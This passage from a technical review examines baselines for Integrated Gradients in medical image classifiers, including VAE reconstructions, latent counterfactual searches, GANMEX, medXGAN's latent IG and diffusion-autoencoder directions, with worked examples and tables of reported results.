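The first bracket is the effect of the disease, and the second is everything the VAE got wrong. Adding the reconstruction error back to the baseline would now restore the lesion. Nobody has h for a real patient, so only a simulation can separate the two brackets.

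Hassanaly, Brianceau and colleagues (2024) built such a baseline in *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models*. They trained a VAE on healthy people's brain scans, which show how much sugar each region uses. They then dimmed the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects in other healthy scans and had the VAE reconstruct them. They scored each scan by the brightness of those regions relative to the rest of the brain. Healthy originals scored 0.99 to 1.08, and scans with 30% dimming scored 0.82 to 0.91. The VAE restored most of the lost brightness, and its reconstructions of the dimmed scans scored 0.95 to 1.03.

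The VAE's reconstruction errors are almost as large as the change of interest. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstruction of a dimmed scan and the reconstruction of its healthy original scored 0.988, but a healthy scan and its own reconstruction scored only 0.88, partly because the VAE lost the folds of the cortex. These errors hid the simulated disease when the dimming was below about 20%, and the typical reduction in Alzheimer's is around 25%. With such a baseline, IG would spread attribution over the cortical folds of every patient, to the extent that the classifier is sensitive to them.

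Making a VAE reconstruct scans more accurately can make it worse at detecting anomalies, as Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*. They trained VAEs on the same type of scan with different weights β on the KL term. The ratio in the table is the error in recovering the healthy scan from a dimmed one, divided by the error when the input was already healthy, so 1 is ideal. Precision measures how well the difference between input and reconstruction picks out the dimmed region.

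| Model | Error on healthy scans (×10⁻³) | Error ratio at 30% dimming | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 48 |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 51 |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 56 |
| β = 50, raised in cycles during training | 1.22 | 1.35 | 56 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.31 | 56 |

Among the models with a constant β, the one that copies healthy scans best is worst at removing the disease, because it has become good at copying in general. The usual choice, the model with the lowest reconstruction error, would therefore give the worst baseline. Raising β in cycles helps somewhat, and so does the sparse VAE, which adds noise to latent coordinates that contribute little. But neither made a clear difference in telling 50 real patients from 50 healthy people.

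Results also varied with the random seed. Across 30 training runs of the β = 10 model, those that placed dimmed and healthy scans further apart in the latent space gave worse results. In every run, that distance was at least ten times the distance between two sets of healthy scans. Hassanaly and colleagues had concluded that diseased scans are encoded close to healthy ones, but they had plotted only two principal components of a 256-dimensional code, which could easily miss such a gap.

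Changing the type of generator doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection using Bayesian flow networks* (2025), a diffusion model reconstructed healthy brain scans much better than a VAE but was worse at detecting anomalies. A newer type of model, the Bayesian flow network, did well at both. The training data also have to be clean. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review, cites evidence that detection can suffer significantly when as little as 3% of the supposedly healthy scans contain disease. According to the same review, methods that force the model to change its input can also alter healthy tissue.

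Even a perfect healthy reconstruction might not lower the classifier's score. If the classifier relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves, and the healthy training scans also have that mark, the VAE will reproduce it. Computing f(x′) reveals the problem but doesn't fix it. The usual next step is to use the classifier to guide a search for a code that changes its decision.

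## Baselines found by searching the latent space for a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that stays close to the original but that the classifier assigns to another class. A search with a VAE starts from the input's latent code and changes it in small steps that raise the decoded image's score for the target class. The search stops when the score is high enough, and the last decoded image becomes the IG baseline. If the search succeeds, the baseline's score for the original class is low by construction, whereas a baseline from a VAE trained only on healthy scans may still score high for that class.

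### Earlier latent searches

Researchers were running such searches several years before anyone used the results as baselines. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, wanted to see how a classifier behaves at its decision boundary, the border between inputs it assigns to different classes. Gradient descent on the pixels themselves crosses the boundary easily, but it usually produces an adversarial example that looks the same as the original. They therefore moved the latent code of a generative model, looking for the z that minimises

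distance(x, D(z)) + λ × loss(f(D(z)), target class)

The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, and the weight λ sets how much this confidence matters relative to staying close to x. The search returns the decoded image at the point where the label switches. In a toy example where all the data lie on a parabola, the latent search follows the parabola to the decision boundary, while an adversarial search can end up far from the parabola.

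Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, used a similar search to advise people who face an unfavourable credit decision. Their algorithm, REVISE, encodes a client's financial records with a VAE and takes gradient steps until the classifier's decision changes. The differences between the old and new records are changes the client could make. They chose λ, which here multiplies the distance term, by cross-validation.

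A decoder doesn't guarantee that the features it generates are consistent with each other. For a client the classifier predicted would default, REVISE produced a counterfactual with a largest bill over the last six months of about 1,549 and a most recent bill of about 2,060. Each number is plausible alone, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the two are contradictory. An image decoder can make the same kind of mistake, such as a heart shadow that doesn't quite fit the lungs, and it is much harder to notice.

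Geiger and colleagues credit Dravid and colleagues with introducing the use of counterfactuals as baselines, in work with a different type of generator. Geiger and colleagues built their method around this idea and tested it on three kinds of medical data.

### The algorithm

Their VAE compresses a 512 × 512 image into a code of 512 numbers. The classifier is a Swin Transformer, an image network that they took with weights from training on ImageNet and trained further on the medical data. Both networks stay fixed during the search, which looks for the code that minimises

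−ln p(healthy | D(z)) + λ‖x − D(z)‖²

The first term is the classification term. It is 0.69 when the classifier gives the decoded image a 50% probability of being healthy, and 0.01 at 99%. The second is the similarity term, which keeps the decoded image close to the input. The procedure is:

1. Encode the input to get the starting code, z₀ = E(x).
2. Decode the current code and feed the image to the classifier.
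3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the code, working back through the classifier and then the decoder.
4. Update the code with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the probability of "healthy" reaches 0.99, or for at most 50 updates.
6. Decode the final code and run ordinary IG along the straight line from that image to the original x.

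Step 3 distinguishes this search from an adversarial attack. The gradient reaches the code only through the decoder, so the search can change the image only in ways that changing the code can produce. It cannot find a pattern of pixel noise that would fool the classifier unless the decoder can generate that pattern.

In practice Geiger and colleagues set λ to zero, which removes the similarity term. They reason that D(z₀) is already very close to x and that the search stops as soon as it reaches the threshold. Without the similarity term, the result depends heavily on the optimiser. When a coordinate's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves the coordinate by about the learning rate at every step, even if the gradient is tiny. The learning rate was 0.1 for manometry and brain scans and 0.02 for chest X-rays, so in 50 steps a coordinate could move by about 5 or 1 respectively, while the prior's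 standard deviation is 1. Coordinates that barely affect the diagnosis can therefore move as far as the ones that determine it, which may change some of the patient's anatomy. A positive λ would limit this movement, as it does in REVISE.

The parts of the algorithm correspond to Geiger and colleagues' three conditions for semantic missingness. The threshold is meant to remove the evidence for disease, the decoder to keep the baseline on the data manifold, and the starting point to keep it close to the input. None of these is certain to work. For example, a search that uses up its 50 updates may return an image that the classifier still classifies as diseased, so the score of every baseline is worth checking.

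Training the VAE took between 28 and 65 minutes on one graphics card, and searching for a baseline then took about two seconds for a manometry recording or brain scan.

The latent space also makes it easy to produce many similar baselines. Geiger and colleagues draw 50 codes from a normal distribution centred on the solution z*, decode them all and average the attributions, as in Expected Gradients. Sampling and decoding the extra codes added only about 0.03 seconds to baseline generation. Averaging should smooth out the oddities of any one decoded image, but all 50 share the decoder's blur, so the attribution due to blur remains. If the distribution is too wide, some of the sampled codes may be back on the diseased side of the boundary, since the search checked only z*.

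### What the two propositions prove

Geiger and colleagues support the method with two mathematical results about an ideal baseline c, which they call the perfect counterfactual. If S is the smallest set of features responsible for the prediction, then by definition c equals x on every feature outside S, the classifier's prediction on c is neutral, and f(x) − f(c) depends only on the features in S.

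The first proposition is that IG with baseline c gives zero attribution to every feature outside S, and that the attributions inside S add up to f(x) − f(c). The first part holds because each attribution contains the factor (xᵢ − cᵢ), which is zero outside S. The second part follows from completeness, since all the attributions add up to f(x) − f(c) and those outside S are zero.

This is correct, but the proof uses only the part of the definition that requires the baseline to match the input outside S. The same guarantee would hold outside a black square painted over a tumour. It would also hold if we kept the ideal baseline but replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. In both cases, all of the attribution would fall on the chosen region, whatever the classifier had learned.

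The definition is supposed to rule this out by requiring S to contain the features responsible for the prediction, but finding those features is the problem attribution is meant to solve. For example, a doctor might outline the tumour in a scan, and that region might be used as S, when the classifier relies on a label in the corner. A baseline that changes only the tumour will then give the label no attribution. The proposition also gives no rule for dividing the credit among the features in S.

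The second proposition deals with imperfect baselines. Write A(b) for the vector of average gradients along the line from a baseline b to x, so that IG(x; b) = (x − b) ∘ A(b), where ∘ means multiplying feature by feature. The difference between the attributions from b and from the ideal baseline c is

IG(x; b) − IG(x; c) = (x − c) ∘ (A(b) − A(c)) + (c − b) ∘ A(b)

The proof makes two assumptions about the classifier. Its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and no entry of the gradient is larger than G in size. At position α, the two straight paths are (1 − α)‖b − c‖ apart, so their gradients differ by at most L(1 − α)‖b − c‖. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives ½L‖b − c‖ as a limit on the difference between A(b) and A(c). The first term on the right is therefore at most ½L‖x − c‖ × ‖b − c‖. The second is at most G‖b − c‖, and adding the two gives

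‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; c)‖ ≤ (½L‖x − c‖ + G) × ‖b − c‖

So the closer a baseline is to the ideal one, the lower the ceiling on its error. A lower ceiling doesn't mean a lower error, though. Take a classifier f = 2x₁ that ignores x₂, with the input at (1, 0.5) and the ideal baseline at (0.2, 0.5). The ideal attributions are 1.6 and 0. The gradient never changes, so L is 0, and G is 2:

| Baseline | Distance from ideal | Upper bound on error | Actual error |
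|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The baseline that is four times as far away gives exactly the right answer, because it differs from the ideal only in a feature that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Pixel distance gives every pixel equal weight, even though some pixels affect the output more than others.

The bound may also be too loose to matter for a real network. It is informative only if the right side is smaller than the attributions themselves, and the gradient of a deep network can change sharply over short distances. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the gradient jumps, so there may be no finite L at all. (The Swin Transformer uses smoother units and avoids this particular problem.)

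### Implanted tumours

It takes experiments to find out whether closer baselines give better attributions in practice, but nobody has the ideal baseline for a real patient. Geiger and colleagues therefore implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of the healthy brain scans and trained a new classifier to tell the two halves apart. For each altered scan, the original is an exact counterfactual.

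They moved the baseline gradually from the exact counterfactual to the generated ones and then to a black image. At each point they measured a mean squared error, the overlap with the implanted object, and the share of attribution outside it. All three got steadily worse as the baseline moved away from the exact counterfactual.

Part of this result was guaranteed. The exact counterfactual matches the altered scan everywhere outside the implant, so by the first proposition no attribution can fall there, and localisation could only get worse with other baselines. The gradual decline is more informative, because it means a moderately good counterfactual still provides part of the benefit. But the baselines all lie on one path that ends at black. The experiment doesn't include distant baselines that differ from the ideal in harmless ways, like the one in the table, so it supports closeness to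 the ideal only as a rule of thumb.

On the real datasets, Geiger and colleagues ran a similar test by adding more and more noise to the generated baselines, until they were about as far from their original versions as the black image is. Attribution quality fell on all three datasets. But noise makes an image less realistic as well as more distant, so this test can't show which of the two changes lowered attribution quality.

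### Results on three medical datasets

For the main comparison, Geiger and colleagues used only images of disease that the classifier got right and that came with an outline of the diseased region. This left 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain MRI scans with a tumour. The results therefore don't cover wrong diagnoses, which arguably most need an explanation.

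One of their measures is the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the outline has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, gives these figures:

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| White | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
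| Blurred | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| VAE counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Average over 50 VAE counterfactuals | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The gain is largest for manometry, and the IG formula shows why. Suppose a pressure wave is missing, so a pixel has the value 0 where a healthy recording would have 0.6. More pressure there would lower the disease score, say with an average gradient of −2. A black baseline also has the value 0 there, so the pixel gets no attribution. With the counterfactual as baseline, the change is 0 − 0.6 and the attribution is −0.6 × −2 = 1.2, so the missing wave counts as evidence for disease. In the same version of the paper, the share of attribution outside the diseased region is 0.73 with the counterfactual baseline, compared with 0.82 for Expected Gradients, the best of the standard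 baselines.

On brain scans, counterfactuals improve only slightly on the black baseline. The share outside the tumour falls from 0.65 with the black baseline to 0.62 with one counterfactual and 0.61 with 50. Contrast agent makes these tumours bright, so they already differ strongly from black.

The VAE's results are weaker on the chest X-rays, where a single counterfactual scores 0.79, below black, white and blur. White scores highest, at 0.83. A collapsed lung leaves a dark area, which differs most from a white baseline, just as a bright tumour differs most from a black one. On both datasets, someone who knew whether the disease looks bright or dark could therefore pick a constant baseline that does about as well as the VAE, without training a model. The counterfactual's advantage is that it doesn't require this knowledge. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals raises the chest score to 0.82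 and lowers the share of attribution outside the outline from 0.90 to 0.86, slightly better than blur at 0.87.

Geiger and colleagues say that their chest counterfactuals in particular were often unrealistic or not meaningful. Timings in the revised paper suggest a reason. The average search took 2.44 seconds on manometry and 0.06 seconds on chest X-rays. Searches are limited to 50 updates, so a manometry update must take at least about 0.05 seconds. Unless updates are much faster on chest X-rays, the search there stops after very few, each of which moves a coordinate by only about 0.02. The baseline would then be little more than the VAE's plain reconstruction of the diseased lung. The classifier might still label it healthy, because a collapsed lung often shows up as a thin line and some missing fine texture, and blur removes these signs. That would also explain why the VAE and the blurred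 baseline perform so similarly here.

Healthy images of other patients are an obvious alternative to generated ones, since they are certain to be realistic and need no search. Geiger and colleagues tried the average of all the healthy images, one healthy image at random, and Expected Gradients with 50 random healthy images. All three consistently did worse than the counterfactual baselines. Real healthy scans lack only closeness to the patient's own scan, so this is fairly direct evidence that closeness helps with localisation in medical images. (In the splicing experiments by Jha and colleagues, real exons were better baselines than a generated one, but they were competing with the decoded zero code, which has no connection to the input either.)

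Another shortcut is to skip IG and display the raw difference between the input and its counterfactual. A baseline that changes only the diseased region will produce well-localised maps for almost any classifier, so high scores might reflect only how well the VAE removes disease. The raw difference tests this possibility because it contains everything the VAE contributes but none of the classifier's gradients. It scored significantly worse than IG with counterfactual baselines on nearly every measure and dataset, so the gradients do contribute, probably by suppressing changes that the classifier isn't sensitive to, such as lost texture.

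The one exception was the area under the precision–recall curve on manometry. The counterfactual baseline also improved most on the standard ones for manometry, so much of that improvement may come from the VAE's representation of a normal swallow.

### Neutral baselines and opposite-class baselines

A threshold of 0.99 produces a baseline that the classifier confidently labels healthy. The searches in xGEMs and REVISE stop as soon as the label switches, when a two-class classifier is still nearly undecided. The stopping point therefore determines which kind of baseline a search produces, and people disagree about which kind is better.

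The original advice for IG, from Sundararajan and colleagues, was to choose a baseline for which the classifier's score is near zero. Whether this means a healthy baseline or a neutral one depends on which output the user explains. If the score is the probability of disease and there are only two classes, a score near zero means that the classifier gives the image a probability near 1 of being healthy. If the score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a score of zero means a probability of 50%. Geiger and colleagues are not quite consistent about which kind of baseline they want, since their perfect counterfactual has a neutral prediction but their search aims for 99% confidence that the image is healthy.

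To see how much depends on the choice, suppose a classifier's log-odds for a collapsed lung are 4 × air − 4 × markings, where "air" measures the dark area around the lung and "markings" measures the normal lung texture. The patient has air = 1 and markings = 0, so the log-odds are 4, which is a probability of 98%.

| Baseline | Air | Markings | Log-odds | Credit to air | Credit to missing markings |
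|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Halfway to healthy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy | 0 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two baselines are equally neutral for the classifier, because the empty image has no signs of either class and the signs in the halfway image cancel out. But the missing markings get credit only when the halfway image is the baseline, so neutrality alone isn't enough to choose between them. Tan's argument that a baseline should be uninformative supports using the empty image, which fails when the sign of disease is a missing feature.

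The best argument for a neutral baseline is that the attributions then add up to the score. A borderline patient with a 55% probability of disease has log-odds of 0.2, and a clear case at 99% has 4.6. Against a healthy baseline at 1%, with log-odds of −4.6, the attributions total 4.8 and 9.2. The borderline patient's map is therefore about half as strong as the clear case's, and nearly all of it comes from how healthy the baseline is. Against a neutral baseline the totals are 0.2 and 4.6, which better reflect how little evidence there is in the borderline case.

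On the other hand, an image on the decision boundary is a strange baseline for a patient's image. Training sets contain many images of healthy lungs and collapsed ones but may contain few halfway between, which would make both the decoder and the classifier less reliable there. A doctor also knows what a healthy lung looks like, so they can judge whether the baseline shows one.

The opposite class seems the better choice when it is a meaningful normal state and the question is why the classifier considers this patient ill rather than healthy. It makes less sense for a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes, because no class is the opposite of "dog". When there are several diseases, as in the manometry data, one could also search for a baseline classified as another disease, to explain why the classifier chose one diagnosis over the other. The user should report the baseline's score with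 the heatmap, because the same heatmap means different things when the baseline scores 50% and when it scores 1%.

### When the classifier guides the search

Using a classifier to find the baseline for explaining its own decisions is somewhat circular. This doesn't affect the arithmetic of IG, since completeness holds for any baseline. But it is misleading to describe the result as "the same patient, but healthy", because the search only guarantees an image that this classifier scores as healthy, and that score depends on what the classifier has learned.

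In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2022), Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues stamped the word PNEUMONIA in the top left corner of every abnormal chest X-ray, trained a classifier on the altered data, and searched an autoencoder's latent space for counterfactuals. To turn an abnormal image into one classified as normal, the search mostly just removed the word. Using such an image as an IG baseline would put the attribution on the word, which would be a faithful explanation of a bad classifier. But the supposedly healthy baseline would still show diseased lungs.

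Joshi and colleagues found the same effect with photographs of faces in their *xGEMs* experiments. They trained one hair-colour classifier on ordinary data and another on data in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. They then searched for counterfactuals with the other hair colour and used a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed. It changed in 17% of cases with the ordinary classifier and 43% with the biased one. For blond women, the figure rose from 5% to 50%. The biased classifier's counterfactuals also changed the background more than the hair.

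This makes latent search a good way to discover that a classifier is biased, which is why Joshi and colleagues proposed it. It is less suitable as a source of baselines, because the 17% for the ordinary classifier is also well above zero. Some of those changes may come from the generator, which learned from photographs in which hair colour and gender are correlated. A user who sees a changed face can't easily tell whether the classifier or the generator is responsible. IG helps somewhat, since it assigns no attribution to changes that don't affect the classifier's output.

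A subtler problem is that the classifier's gradients affect the explanation twice, once in the search and again in IG. Suppose the log-odds for disease are 6 × label + 3 × lesion − 4, where "label" is a mark left by one hospital's scanner, and both features are 1 in the input. The log-odds are then 5. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives 6 to the label and 3 to the lesion. Suppose instead that a search finds the baseline by plain gradient descent, using the features as the latent code and stopping when the log-odds reach zero. The search lowers each feature in proportion to its weight, so the label falls by 2/3 and the lesion by 1/3. IG multiplies these changes by the weights again, giving 4 to the label and 1 to the lesion. The label gets four times as much credit as the lesion, although its weight is only twice as large.

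With Adam, both features would fall at the same rate, by 5/9 each, and the credits would be 3.3 and 1.7, which restores the ratio of two to one. So the explanation of a fixed classifier depends partly on which optimiser found the baseline. A real decoder mixes the features, and no simple rule like this holds, but there is no reason to expect the effect to vanish. Running the search with two optimisers and comparing the heatmaps would be an easy test.

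The stopping rule is also a problem, because a probability of 0.99 doesn't mean the same thing for every classifier. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match their accuracy. An overconfident classifier may reach 0.99 just past the decision boundary, after hardly any change to the image, which could also explain the very short searches on chest X-rays. Thiagarajan and colleagues compared a plain search with one that used a calibrated classifier and its uncertainty estimates. On 500 test images, with settings that moved the codes about equally far, the plain search reached the target class in 68% of cases and the search with the calibrated classifier in 87%.

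A second classifier, trained separately and preferably on data from another hospital, would be a reasonable safeguard. If it also scores the baseline as healthy, the search is unlikely to have exploited a quirk of the first classifier. Both classifiers could still rely on the same shortcut if it is present in both sets of training data.

Joshi and colleagues suggest another option for features that must not change, such as a loan applicant's age or sex. They condition the generator on these features so that the search can alter only the others. In a hospital, this would keep the baseline recognisable as the same patient. It would also tend to hide the classifier's reliance on the fixed features. The parts of a scan that reveal a patient's sex, for example, would hardly differ between baseline and input, so IG would give them almost no attribution.

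## Counterfactual baselines from GANs and diffusion models

Counterfactual baselines can also come from generators that make sharper images than a VAE, which should reduce the reconstruction error that IG picks up. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random codes or existing images into new images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator trains on the discriminator's output instead of a squared error, so blurring an uncertain edge doesn't lower its loss. However, GANs are harder to train than VAEs, and an ordinary GAN has no encoder, so explaining a real image first requires finding a code that reproduces it.

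### Why class A and not class B

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, wanted to explain why a classifier chose one class over a specific alternative. Suppose a classifier sorts apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness is a good reason to prefer "apple" to "banana", but oranges are round too, so the reason for preferring "apple" to "orange" should be colour.

One could keep the black baseline and attribute the difference between the two scores, S_A − S_B. Shih and colleagues argue that the resulting map would be almost the same as the map for class A alone. On the way from a black image to an apple, for example, the probability of "orange" probably stays near zero, and so does its gradient. In their experiments, maps from a zero baseline hardly varied with the choice of class B.

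They therefore want a baseline that the classifier assigns to B, that looks realistic, and that is as close to the input as possible. This means finding the x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S_B(x′)

where R(x′) is the probability that x′ is a realistic image. The searches in xGEMs and REVISE have similar distance and class terms, but they rely on the decoder for realism.

GANMEX doesn't solve this problem separately for each image. It trains a generator to produce the answer in one pass, starting from StarGAN, an existing GAN that translates images from one class to another. StarGAN normally trains its own network to check the class of the result. Shih and colleagues replace that network with the classifier they want to explain, keeping its weights fixed, and add a similarity term. With x′ = G(x, B), the generator minimises

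λ₁ log(1 − R(x′)) − λ₂ log S_B(x′) + λ₃‖x − G(x′, A)‖₁ + λ₄‖x − x′‖₁

R is now the discriminator's estimate of whether the image is real. The λ₃ term penalises any difference between the input and the baseline translated back to class A, which helps training converge. The λ₄ term keeps the baseline itself close to the input. Both terms use absolute differences because squared differences would bring back the blur.

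The classifier thus shapes the generator during training, whereas in a latent search it guides each image's baseline separately. Producing a baseline takes between 9 and 96 milliseconds, but every new classifier needs a new GAN, which took 5 hours to train for handwritten digits and 24 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The generator doesn't have to compress the image into a short code. This preserves detail but makes it easier to introduce faint pixel patterns that fool the classifier, and the discriminator may not detect them all.

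### How well GANMEX works

Shih and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using images in which an object (a pizza or a stop sign) sits on a scene (a bedroom or a bamboo forest). Each of the four combinations is a class. The attribution should fall on the object if A and B have the same scene, and on the scene if they have the same object. The score is the average attribution in the shared region divided by the average in the region that differs, so lower is better.

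| Baseline for IG | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Nearest training image of class B | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Random training images of class B (Expected Gradients) | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| GANMEX | 0.46 | 1.03 |

GANMEX does best in both columns. When only the scene differs, however, its score of 1.03 means the attribution is still slightly stronger on the shared object than on the scene, and its lead over Expected Gradients is small. Most of the improvement over the black baseline in that column comes from using any baseline of class B.

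How much closer the GAN's baselines are to the input depends on the data. On photographs of house numbers, the average distance from input to baseline was 3.42 with GANMEX, 5.94 with the nearest training image and 26.52 with a black image. On handwritten digits, the distances for GANMEX and the nearest training image were almost the same, at 7.17 and 7.18.

Other measures gave mixed results. When Shih and colleagues inverted the 100 highest-ranked pixels of a handwritten digit one after another, the score difference fell fastest with GANMEX (1.42, against 1.26 for Expected Gradients and 0.61 for a black baseline; higher is better). On CIFAR-10, Expected Gradients was slightly ahead. It was also well ahead on a measure of how closely each pixel's attribution matches the effect of changing that pixel alone, scoring 0.55 to GANMEX's 0.27 on house numbers. In a test that removes the highest-ranked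 pixels and retrains the classifier, the nearest training image scored better than GANMEX, 0.295 to 0.249.

Shih and colleagues ran weight-randomisation tests on a digit classifier, replacing its weights with random numbers one layer at a time from the output back towards the input. With a zero baseline, the maps from IG and two other attribution methods still showed the digit. Because the background is black, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) confines the attribution to the digit's strokes whatever the weights are, which explains the apparent conflict with the finding that IG passes such tests. The maps from Expected Gradients changed more but kept a rough outline of the digit, while those from GANMEX lost its shape.

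The GANMEX baselines changed too, presumably because Shih and colleagues retrained the generator with each randomised classifier. So the test shows that the whole procedure depends on the classifier, but not how much of that dependence comes from IG's gradients. The test also relies on visual judgement of a few digits.

They then trained a GAN that used its own class network instead of the classifier. Its baselines looked much like those from GANMEX, but neither the baselines nor the maps changed noticeably after the classifier's weights were randomized. This is a practical example of the weakness in Geiger and colleagues' first proposition.

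Another ablation removed terms from the loss. Shih and colleagues coloured the digits red, green or blue at random, so that colour had nothing to do with the class. Without the similarity term, the baseline for a red digit could be green. The λ₃ term doesn't prevent this, because a generator that turns red into green and green back into red reproduces the original perfectly. Too much weight on the class term made the baselines noisy and unrealistic, while too much weight on the similarity term left them almost identical to the input.

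GANMEX can also help explain mistakes when the correct class is used as B. For a ship misclassified as an aeroplane, the map highlighted the pointed front and the place where a sea horizon would normally be. Shih and colleagues expect the method to perform worse with many classes or few images per class, because the GAN has to learn every translation between classes.

### Latent Integrated Gradients

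Geiger and colleagues trace the idea of a counterfactual baseline to *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022), though GANMEX had appeared a year earlier. medXGAN is a GAN for medical images that is meant to encode the patient's anatomy in one latent vector, z₁, and the disease in another, z₂. During training, z₂ is always 0 for healthy images and random for diseased ones, because disease can take many forms. A fixed classifier checks that each generated image belongs to the requested class.

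To explain a real scan, one searches for the z₁ and z₂ whose image best matches the scan's pixels and its classifier output. Setting z₂ to zero then gives a healthy version with the same anatomy, without any further search. Latent Integrated Gradients (LIG) moves between the two images by scaling z₂:

LIG = [G(z₁, z₂) − G(z₁, 0)] × ∫₀¹ ∂f(G(z₁, αz₂))/∂x dα

This formula resembles IG but generally lacks completeness. The generator turns the straight line in z₂ into a curve in pixel space, and the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient along that curve by the pixel's total change. For example, suppose f = x₁·x₂ and the generator moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the curve (α, α²). The average gradients are 1/3 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions add up to 5/6, although the output rises by 1. A path integral instead multiplies the gradient by the feature's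 movement at every point, which gives attributions of 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 1.

The evidence for LIG itself is thin. Dravid and colleagues report that on brain scans it gives non-zero attribution to about a fifth as many pixels as IG with a black baseline. They call this better localisation, but a map can mark fewer pixels and still mark the wrong ones, and they didn't compare the maps with outlines of the tumours. Their other main test used the raw difference between the two generated images instead of LIG. Replacing the pixels marked by this difference with the image's mean brightness lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.97 on brain scans and 0.91 on chest X-rays. The drops were 0.89 and 0.83 for Grad-CAM, an older method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer.

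The classifier assigned the requested class to 99.2% of the generated brain scans but classified only 85.2% of real scans correctly. The generator has learned to reproduce the features this classifier associates with disease, including the mistaken ones. Its healthy images are therefore circular in the same way as those from a latent search.

Geiger and colleagues object that the real scan x doesn't appear in the formula. Every point on the path is synthetic, including the endpoint that represents the patient's scan. Repeated searches for the codes of one scan produced nearly the same image, with a similarity of about 0.97 out of 1, but they can all miss the same details. Dravid and colleagues show that on unusually zoomed-in scans, the GAN reproduced some of the structure but lost much of the detail.

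To test LIG, Geiger and colleagues rebuilt it with their own VAE. Their version follows a straight line in pixel space from the decoded counterfactual to the decoded input, so it is ordinary IG applied to the reconstruction x̂. Comparing it with IG on the original input x, using the same baseline, therefore tests one remedy for reconstruction error, which is to explain x̂ instead of x. In the revised version of their paper, the share of attribution outside the diseased region was higher for x̂ than for x, rising from 0.72 to 0.80 on manometry, from 0.88 to 0.96 on chest X-rays and from 0.61 to 0.84 on brain scans.

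This result is surprising if reconstruction error is mostly lost texture, because removing that error should then clean up the map. A likely explanation is that the VAE also fails to reproduce much of the tumour, so the missing part belongs to the reconstruction error and explaining x̂ discards it. If so, VAE baselines localise brain tumours well partly because the VAE reconstructs tumours poorly, and the search for a healthy code contributes less than it appears to. The classifier's gradients may also be less reliable when both ends of the path are blurry, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

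### Counterfactual directions in a diffusion autoencoder

A generator that reconstructs images almost perfectly would weaken the objection to LIG. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they generate new ones by starting from noise and removing it step by step. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that compresses the image's main content into a short code, typically 512 numbers. A second code, a noise image as large as the input, keeps the fine detail. With both codes, the model can reproduce an input very accurately.

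Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, used such a model to explain classifiers whose gradients they couldn't access. They took one image and made many small random changes to its short code. For each new image, they recorded the classifier's output and how different the image looked from the original. They then trained a small network to predict both quantities from the code. The network's gradient gives a direction for changing the code that should change the classifier's decision without changing the image much.

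The same direction also worked for other images. On photographs of faces, a single direction changed the decision for 96.0% of images with an age classifier and 97.5% with a smile classifier. On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. For each new image, the method only has to search for how far to move in that direction.

A version of LIG without gradients then uses the images along the direction as its path. For each pixel, it divides the change in the classifier's output between neighbouring images by the change in that pixel, averages these ratios, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. But it credits each pixel with the whole change in output, even though all the pixels change at once.

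Suppose a mouth pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and a cheek pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, both at a steady rate, while the classifier's output rises by 0.9 because of the mouth alone. The mouth pixel's average ratio of output change to pixel change is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and multiplying this by the pixel's change of 0.6 gives an attribution of 0.9. The cheek pixel's ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and multiplying by 0.1 also gives 0.9, even though the cheek has no effect on the output. The attributions of changed pixels differ only because of how their changes are timed along the path.

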